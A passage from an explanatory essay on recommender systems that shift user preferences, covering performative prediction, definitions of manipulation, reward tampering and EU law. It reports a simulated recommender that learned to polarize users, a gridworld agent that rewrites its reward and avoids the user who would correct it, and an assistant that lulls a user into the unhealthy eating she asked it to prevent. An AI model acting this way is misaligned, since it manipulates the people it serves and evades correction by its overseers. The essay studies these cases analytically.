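The premise that a Goodhart failure separates proxy from target comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The claim that the target stays fixed is about the function *G*, which gives the same state the same score however hard anyone optimizes. The world's score can still change, since changing it is the purpose of optimization. If the state included the reader's tastes, an outrage visit could score 4 in one state and 9 in another while *G* stayed fixed. But the outrage feed would then score higher, and there would be no failure to explain.

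Neth's more recent *Against Proxy Optimization* also holds the standard fixed. It considers a true utility function that depends on many features of the world and a proxy that depends on only some of them. If every improvement uses up limited resources, maximizing the proxy drives each omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Neth shows that the result is worse than the starting point if the world begins with some of an omitted feature and every feasible outcome with the minimum of that feature is worse than the starting point.

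Suppose the news reader cares about being well informed, which engagement doesn't measure. A feed of nothing but outrage leaves the reader as poorly informed as possible, and by the reader's original values, no amount of excitement makes up for the loss. Neth's condition holds, and the feed has made things worse. But if the reader stops caring about being informed, the condition fails by the reader's new values. The theorem is correct for either utility function, but it doesn't determine which one we should use.

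The models and simulations described earlier support the premise that a recommender can, at least in principle, change its target. The claim that this can be a failure is harder to defend. By the reader's current values, ten outrage visits were worth 75 and nothing went wrong. Anyone who thinks something did go wrong must be using another standard, such as the reader's original values or a view about what is good for people. But that standard can then be the target, and engagement's failure to track it is an ordinary Goodhart failure.

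The argument avoids this only if the complaint is about how the reader changed rather than the result. Someone might object to a company changing people's tastes for profit even if the new tastes were better by every standard. A better proxy for the result wouldn't answer that objection.

#### Keeping the target fixed

One reply to the argument is that the true target was always welfare, and engagement was only a proxy for it. If things like knowledge, health or friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, then the target doesn't change when people's tastes do, and changing those tastes is one way for the proxy to fail. This reply is less help to someone who thinks that people are better off when they get what they want, because on that view the target still changes with their preferences.

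A company could also choose a fixed standard, such as its users' original preferences, but it would then not count acquired tastes that users welcome as a benefit.

Another reply is that the causal variant already covers moving targets. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind there, and the model will no longer hold. They point out that this can happen without any mistake or uncertainty on the builder's part, and the same is true of a company that knows exactly how its feed changes people. But the windmills don't change what anyone wants from the wind, and the builder wants electricity both before and after they go up.

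The causal variant therefore covers preference change for people who judge it by a fixed standard, so they don't need a separate category. Such a category would be useful mainly to people who want to serve users' current preferences but still object to some ways of changing them.

#### Proposals for other categories

*Goodhart Taxonomy* says that there are at least four mechanisms, which leaves room for more, but a changing target doesn't seem to have been accepted as one. A later attempt to rebuild the list, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, counts an intervention as a Goodhart failure if the result falls short of our expectations and we then see that we should have intervened differently. By this definition, the answer depends on who judges the result. A user who has come to love outrage doesn't wish that the app had shown something else, and so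 wouldn't count the change as a failure.

Campbell's law, a relative of Goodhart's law from social science, allows for changes in the thing people measure. It holds that when people rely heavily on an indicator to make decisions, it tends to corrupt the social process it is meant to monitor. But calling the change corruption assumes a standard by which the process got worse.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) distinguishes perverse incentives from value capture, a distinction closer to the one in the argument. Nguyen discusses the *US News* rankings of law schools, using research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Administrators faced perverse incentives, since they had to chase a higher rank to attract donations and applications even if their own values hadn't changed. Many applicants, however, came to care about the rank itself instead of working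 out what they wanted from a legal education, which Nguyen calls value capture. It happens when people whose values are rich or still forming encounter a simplified expression of value, often a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it.

For those applicants, the measure replaced what it was supposed to measure, which resembles a target moving toward its proxy. The news reader's case is somewhat different, because the reader never sees an engagement score and so can't adopt it as a goal. Value capture is a better description of what happens to people who post than to people who watch. One of Nguyen's examples is someone who joins Twitter to connect with people and have fun, then comes to care more about likes, retweets and followers. Nguyen includes voluntary cases and doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong.

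### Predictions that change what they predict

There is a mathematical theory of such effects, but it does not settle which preferences a recommender should satisfy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the population they predict. Its main example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. It also lists recommendations, which shape preferences and therefore what people consume.

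Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once a company deploys that model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's error on a single case *Z*. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

The settings appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the behavior. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for a model to be good:

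- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, taking account of how each would change people.

A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows how these can differ. Half of an app's readers lean toward political stories and half lean away from them. Without the app's influence, a reader who leans toward politics would click on a political story 70% of the time. But the app shows such stories more prominently when it predicts a click, so the true chance of a click rises by 2 points for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0.

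| Model | Predicted chance of a click | True chance after deployment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the app had any influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

(The figures for readers who lean away from politics are the mirror image, such as 30% instead of 70%, and the errors are the same.)

Retraining leads to the stable model. The first model predicts 70%, but the observed rate is 74%, so the company retrains it to predict 74%. The true chance then becomes 74.8%, and after a few more rounds the prediction and the true chance both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and people's behavior isn't too sensitive to changes in the model.

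In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea of a prediction that comes true despite its own influence to economists of the 1950s. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a company collects while using such a model never give it a reason to change the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can still be far from optimal.

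The optimal model in the table is a worse forecast than the stable one, since it predicts 83% when the truth is 77%. Its error is still lower because it has made readers' behavior more predictable, which reduces the error more than exaggerating increases it. This is a small version of what Russell described in *Human Compatible*, except that the company optimizes accuracy instead of clicks.

#### Learning and steering

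To separate these effects, suppose that a company now uses model φ and is considering model θ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's error on people as they behave now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this error "learning". The part in brackets is the change in error caused by changing people's behavior, which they call "steering". A company that steers successfully benefits from what Krueger and colleagues call "auto-induced distributional shift".

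If the app now uses the stable model, that model has an error of 0.188 on current data and the optimal model has an error of 0.194. Once deployed, the optimal model would lower its error to 0.183 by steering readers. An engineer who tested it on existing logs would reject it, but an A/B test that gave it time to affect readers would favor it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) likewise lists A/B testing as one way a company can choose a model for its effects on people, and classes training on historical data alone as learning. This agrees with Russell's endnote about supervised learning and A/B tests.

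Engagement can be split the same way. If the news app has been showing only reporting, ten visits of outrage would get 40 in engagement from the reader's current preferences. Changing those preferences adds 35, for a total of 75. Reporting gets 60 without changing them, so outrage gets more engagement only because it changes the reader's preferences.

Performative risk is measured on people as they are after the model has influenced them. For an app that optimizes engagement, this means using the values readers hold when they use the app, so a model can be performatively optimal and still leave people worse off by their original values. The theory also describes observable data rather than preferences themselves. In the example with political stories, the rise to 77% could come entirely from the stories' greater prominence, with no change in what anyone likes.

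The basic version also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. A feed of outrage clips violates this assumption because the reader clicks more after the fifth clip than after the first. To apply the theory, we have to treat all ten visits as a single outcome or use one of the proposed extensions.

### How far a platform can steer

Hardt and colleagues also propose a measure of how much influence a company has. They imagine every change that the company could make to its algorithm and ask how much each would alter people's data on average. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

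*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*₍f₎(*u*))]

Here *n* is the number of people, *z*(*u*) describes person *u* under the present algorithm, *z*₍f₎(*u*) describes that person under change *f*, and dist is some measure of the difference. (Strictly, *P* is a supremum, because there may be no largest value.) Suppose *z* is the time a person spends on outrage clips each week. If the most influential change would alter this by 0, 10 and 50 minutes for an app's three users, the app's power over that behavior is the average, 20 minutes.

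Whoever uses the measure chooses what *z* describes. If it describes preferences, performative power is the largest average preference shift that the company could cause, compared with its present recommender. For a news reader who has seen only reporting, that would be at least 5 points, the difference between valuing outrage at 4 and at 9. Estimating this shift would involve all the difficulties of inferring preferences from behavior.

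Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power has little to gain from steering. If a company trains on existing data and ignores its influence, its performative risk exceeds the lowest possible level by at most 4*LP*, where *L* measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data and *P* is the company's performative power. But even a small gain can matter in an industry where companies launch new models for improvements of a few tenths of a percent.

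Because a platform's power is the largest effect it could have, an experiment with one algorithm can establish only a minimum for that power. Hardt and colleagues suggest finding such a minimum from existing studies of how an item's position affects whether people consume it. If swapping the top two items changes what people consume by a certain amount, the platform has at least that much power over consumption, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what others do. The null results from Facebook don't establish that the company has little power over political attitudes, since another ranking might have more effect.

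The measure also helps explain how market structure might matter. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, people change themselves to win a favorable decision from a company, as when creators adjust their videos to suit a ranking. A monopoly can have a lot of power, and it has the most if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Good alternatives reduce a company's power, because people won't go to more trouble to adapt than the service is worth to them. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, the power of each falls to zero.

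In another model, many companies with the same objective each serve an equal share of people. No single company can steer people much, and the market approaches a stable model as the number of companies grows. If the companies colluded, they would choose an optimal model instead. In the example with political stories, readers would then click 77% of the time instead of 75%.

These results apply better to creators than to audiences. A creator decides whether adapting to the ranking is worth it, but the news reader never decides to acquire a taste for outrage, so the value of the service doesn't limit how far the reader can change. Competition may also come too late. A rival that offers only reporting, worth 6 to the reader, could win the reader over while they still value outrage at 4, but not once they value it at 9.

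## When changing preferences counts as manipulation

People might object to how a recommender changed someone's tastes even if they like the result. They would probably call it manipulation, but manipulation and preference change can each occur without the other. A music service may play a song that a listener turns out to love, which changes a preference without manipulating anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives an example of manipulation without preference change. A recommender could draw users into a long video series and keep them watching because they don't want to waste the time they have already spent, even though they haven't come to like the series.

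Influence is any effect on what a person thinks, wants or does. Rational persuasion influences people by giving them reasons, and coercion does so by leaving them only one acceptable option. Manipulation is a form of influence that does neither, but it isn't the only one. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer without giving reasons, and few people would call that manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, but each definition misses some clear cases.

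### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly. This helps explain why recommenders worry people more than billboards do. A billboard is plainly an advertisement, but users can't see why a particular post appears in their feed.

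People often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) uses guilt trips as a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, and proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something but does not care whether the method of influence reveals any reason to do so. An app that sends a notification every hour could therefore be manipulative even if all its users know that the company wants them back.

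Carelessness also helps answer whether an algorithm without intentions can manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could easily settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that the algorithm only does something similar to manipulation. A third is that the algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent such methods.

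The third response puts the responsibility on people who can do something about it. But the idea of carelessness covers too much when applied to the algorithm itself. Training a recommender on clicks takes no account of whether its recommendations reveal reasons, so even a good documentary would count as manipulation if it ranked highly because people click on it. It makes more sense to ask whether the company looked for manipulative methods and removed the ones it found.

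### Finding evidence for the four criteria

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They consider how to measure each one in an AI system but don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for one with a causal influence diagram, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did, though it is often unclear which variables the diagram should contain. Examining only the reward can miss manipulation, because a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating its training text. An incentive also doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Even so, incentive is the most practical of the four criteria for a company to check. The company can start by checking whether users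 whose tastes have changed engage more.

*Intent* is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They stress that this neither implies that the system has a mind nor excuses its designers. One definition they discuss, which Ashton based on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it.

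The simulated recommender that learned to polarize its users shows how hard these conditions are to apply. It couldn't observe opinions, so strictly speaking it couldn't have intended to make anyone more partisan. At most, it could have intended to make left-wing users click on more left-wing items. It may not have foreseen even that, because Q-learning estimates total reward and doesn't predict what users will do.

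A behavioral test avoids some of this difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test the simulated recommender this way, researchers could retrain it on users who don't become polarized when they see opposing views. If it stopped showing right-wing items to left-wing users, it had been showing them because of their polarizing effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering relies on the same comparison. Nobody can retrain a real recommender on real people who are immune to influence, so a company would have to use simulated users.

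*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion is doubtful, because someone who gives in to nagging knows about the influence and may resent it, but still has other acceptable options.

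Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed a system's influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. Even the designers may not know what the system has learned. Researchers could instead test how well users understand the system, but most people understand recommenders poorly, so nearly every recommender would count as covert and the test wouldn't help identify the manipulative ones.

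The last criterion is *harm*. By one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, which raises the familiar problem of choosing a baseline. Dropping this criterion would avoid the need to judge harm, but all intentional influence would then count as manipulation, including successful teaching by math software.

### Changing the user or changing the score

AI safety researchers have also debated whether a recommender that changes its users is tampering with its reward, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates tampering with a simple game. An agent moves around a grid and is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits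 the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximizes its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that tampers with a user changes its environment rather than its reward rule. The recommender they describe is rewarded for clicks, and nothing it does can alter that rule. The user is part of the environment because their interests affect how likely they are to click. Changing those interests therefore changes how the environment responds to the recommender's actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering, after the transition function, which describes how one state leads to the next.

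Everitt and colleagues take the opposing view. They cite Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, they count this influence as tampering with the reward process. On this view, the user is in effect the scorer, and the code only records the scores. The model of changing reward functions from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, described earlier, also fits this view, because the user's state of mind determines the reward.

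Both descriptions fit the same clicks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment we treat as the reward function. In their game, the two special squares are ordinary parts of the grid unless we decide they are part of the scoring. For a recommender, the answer depends on why the company wants clicks. If the company wants clicks because they sell advertising, the user is part of the environment and the recommender has done its job. But if the company treats clicks as the user's judgment of the service, the recommender has influenced the judgment used to score it.

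The distinction matters in practice because some remedies for reward tampering don't work for users. Several of them assume that knowing the reward function doesn't help predict what will happen next, but knowing a user's interests helps a lot, because they influence the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans think one remedy might carry over. The recommender would be rewarded for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's current preferences, instead of for actual engagement. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep seeing little political content until the company updated the model.

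The agent's behavior also depends on whether it plans for changes to its reward function. In the game, an agent that judges the future by its present reward function, but expects that function to change, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though the function will never change, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. A news app that planned like the first agent would have a reason to stop its readers from developing new tastes.

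Knowing that a recommender changed a user's responses, or changed the scorer, is not enough to determine whether it manipulated anyone. A service that teaches a listener to love jazz and one that makes a voter more partisan both change how the user responds, and both change the scorer if the user scores the recommendations.

### Applying the criteria to three systems

| | Music service that teaches a listener to love jazz | Feed that drifts toward outrage without planning | Recommender that learned to polarize its users |
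|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if jazz fans keep their subscriptions longer | None from the next response alone, but A/B tests may create one | Yes |
| Intent | Only if it recommends jazz because of the effect on taste | No | Yes, by the behavioral test |
| Covertness | Low if the service explains what it is doing | High | High |
| Harm | Unlikely | Depends on the baseline | Depends on whether becoming more partisan is bad for the person |

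The jazz service isn't manipulative if the listener chose a course called "Learn to love jazz." The company may have an incentive and the recommender may intend the change, but the listener knows about it and agreed to it. Suppose instead that the service quietly adds jazz to everyone's playlists because its ranker has learned that jazz fans rarely cancel. The listener may enjoy the music just as much, so a definition that requires harm would not count this as manipulation, but one based on hidden influence would. The second verdict seems better because the listener had no chance to refuse, although the wrong is minor. Kanwal and Tran would also consider how quickly the change happened, since a listener whose taste changed over two years had more opportunities to notice and resist.

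The drifting feed resembles an accident, because no part of the news app's calculation depended on changing its reader's taste. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider a similar case where a system does something covert and harmful while exploring at random. They think calling this manipulation would stretch the definition too far, even if the system had an incentive to do it. That judgment covers only the system. If the company's own tests show that readers' tastes are drifting and it leaves the feed alone because engagement is up, Klenk's charge of carelessness fits the company well.

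The polarizing recommender comes closest to manipulation, because it showed people material they disliked to get more clicks later. The crude baseline in the same study could also polarize its users, but without any such strategy. If manipulation requires intent, only the trained recommender manipulated its users, even where the baseline's users ended up with the same opinions. This distinction may not matter to someone who cares mainly about what happens to people, but it matters more for prevention, because a system that has learned to pursue a change will probably find another way if engineers block the first.

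### When the user approves afterward

Suppose the news reader learns what happened and is glad about it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant instead soothes her worries about her health and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, although the outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

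In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to distrust such satisfaction. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if a person has unconsciously adjusted it to what they can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available and from learning by experience. A reader whose feed contains only outrage may stop wanting reporting, much as the fox stops wanting grapes. The comparison is imperfect because the reader can usually find reporting with a quick search.

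Elster also thought that adaptation is easier to reverse than learning. If the reader's interest in reporting returned once the feed offered it again, their earlier indifference was probably an adaptation. If the reader tried both reporting and outrage and still preferred outrage, they may have learned something or acquired a lasting taste.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner was more sympathetic to adaptive preferences. His paper *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many are rational and worth pursuing, and that a person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. This is plausible for someone who adjusts to an illness or to life in a small town, but less convincing when the process that changed the preference also produced the endorsement.

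Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the changes a recommender causes are good for people. Afterward, 90% of the people who changed for the better approve of the change, as do 60% of those who changed for the worse, and the rest regret it. A person's approval then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to 60%, while regret raises the probability that it was bad from 50% to 80%. Later regret is therefore better evidence of harm in this example than later approval is of benefit. If the recommender made everyone equally likely to approve, approval would be no evidence of whether a change was good.

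Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users afterwards whether they approve of a change, so that judgments are based on what users say. They admit that this wouldn't avoid value judgments. The answers would be more informative if the company first told users how their tastes had changed and why the system had encouraged this, then let them use a different feed for a while. *Recommended Selves* (2026) sets a similar standard, treating manipulation as covert influence that people can't endorse on reflection. It also argues that recommenders can't meet this standard by relying on signals such as watch time, which hardly count as decisions.

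Even fully informed approval afterward wouldn't show that no manipulation had occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution not to return to an abusive partner. She benefits and may well thank him, but it would still have been better if he had helped her without manipulation. Approval can be good evidence that a change didn't harm the person, or a reason to forgive it, but it doesn't mean that the person agreed to the hidden influence at the time.

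### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
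- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The law therefore uses most of the same criteria as Carroll, Chan and colleagues, but it is ambiguous about intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before legislators agreed on the final text, reads "purposefully" as requiring intent, which would exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behavior, and according to its preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban if it has learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending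 it to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to a system, such as by what its designers wanted, what effects they could have foreseen or what the product is for. Foreseeability is the most useful of these for recommenders, because a company can foresee a drift in taste that nobody wanted.

The harm condition may exclude many recommenders. An evening of unwanted scrolling might only keep someone from doing the laundry, though *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that the lost time can add up to years. The condition about informed decisions is a bigger obstacle. A reader who has come to value outrage at 9 knows what the clips are like and chooses them for enjoyment, which looks like an informed decision. To apply the ban, a regulator would probably have to show that the app impaired the reader's decisions earlier, when they still valued outrage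 at only 4.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a broader rule. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An interface can break this rule even if it wasn't meant to manipulate anyone and causes no significant harm. But the rule concerns interfaces, so it applies more clearly to a misleading button than to the order of posts in a feed. Other articles require platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce serious risks from their recommenders, including risks to users' mental well-being.

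In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the same law through addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalized recommender. The case concerned whether TikTok had adequately assessed and reduced the risks of these features, so the Commission didn't have to prove that TikTok had manipulated users or changed what they wanted. This makes the duty to assess risks easier to apply to preference change than either ban. A company can't meet it by saying that nobody intended the change or that its users now like what they see.
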